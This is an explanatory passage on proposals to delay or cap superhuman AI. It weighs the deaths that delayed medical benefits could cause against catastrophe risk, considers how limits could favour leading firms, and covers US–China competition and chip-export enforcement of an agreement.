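Delaying superhuman AI could lead to deaths even if everyone complies. About 60 million people die each year. If superhuman AI would soon produce medicines that prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths, although most of these proposals would leave existing models available, so some of the medical progress would continue. A year's delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe killing all 8 billion people by more than 0.075 percentage points. People who think the danger is imaginary won't accept that a delay would reduce it even that much, and those who take it seriously still have to show that developers would use the year to make AI safer.

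Limits could also protect the companies that are already ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford auditors and secure data centres, while a new competitor may not be able to. If the leading companies help to write the rules, they may choose measures that suit them. A fixed limit on capability, however, would weaken the leader's position, because it would stop the leader first and let everyone else catch up. A rule that slowed every company by the same proportion would preserve that position much better.

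The main objection in Washington to a fixed limit is that it would let China catch up. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the United States led China by "at least several months." If American developers stopped at a limit for a year, Chinese developers could reach the same level within that year, even if China had signed the agreement too. They could then move ahead if China had not signed.

An agreement to limit these systems would depend mainly on the United States and China. A country that stayed out would need tens of thousands of advanced chips to take advantage of the others' restraint, and hardly any other country has both the chips and the developers. If the United States and China agreed, they could refuse to supply chips to countries that didn't, much as the United States now restricts chip sales to China. But China has no strong reason to help enforce a system that relies on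 controls aimed at China, so the United States would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to better chips under inspection.
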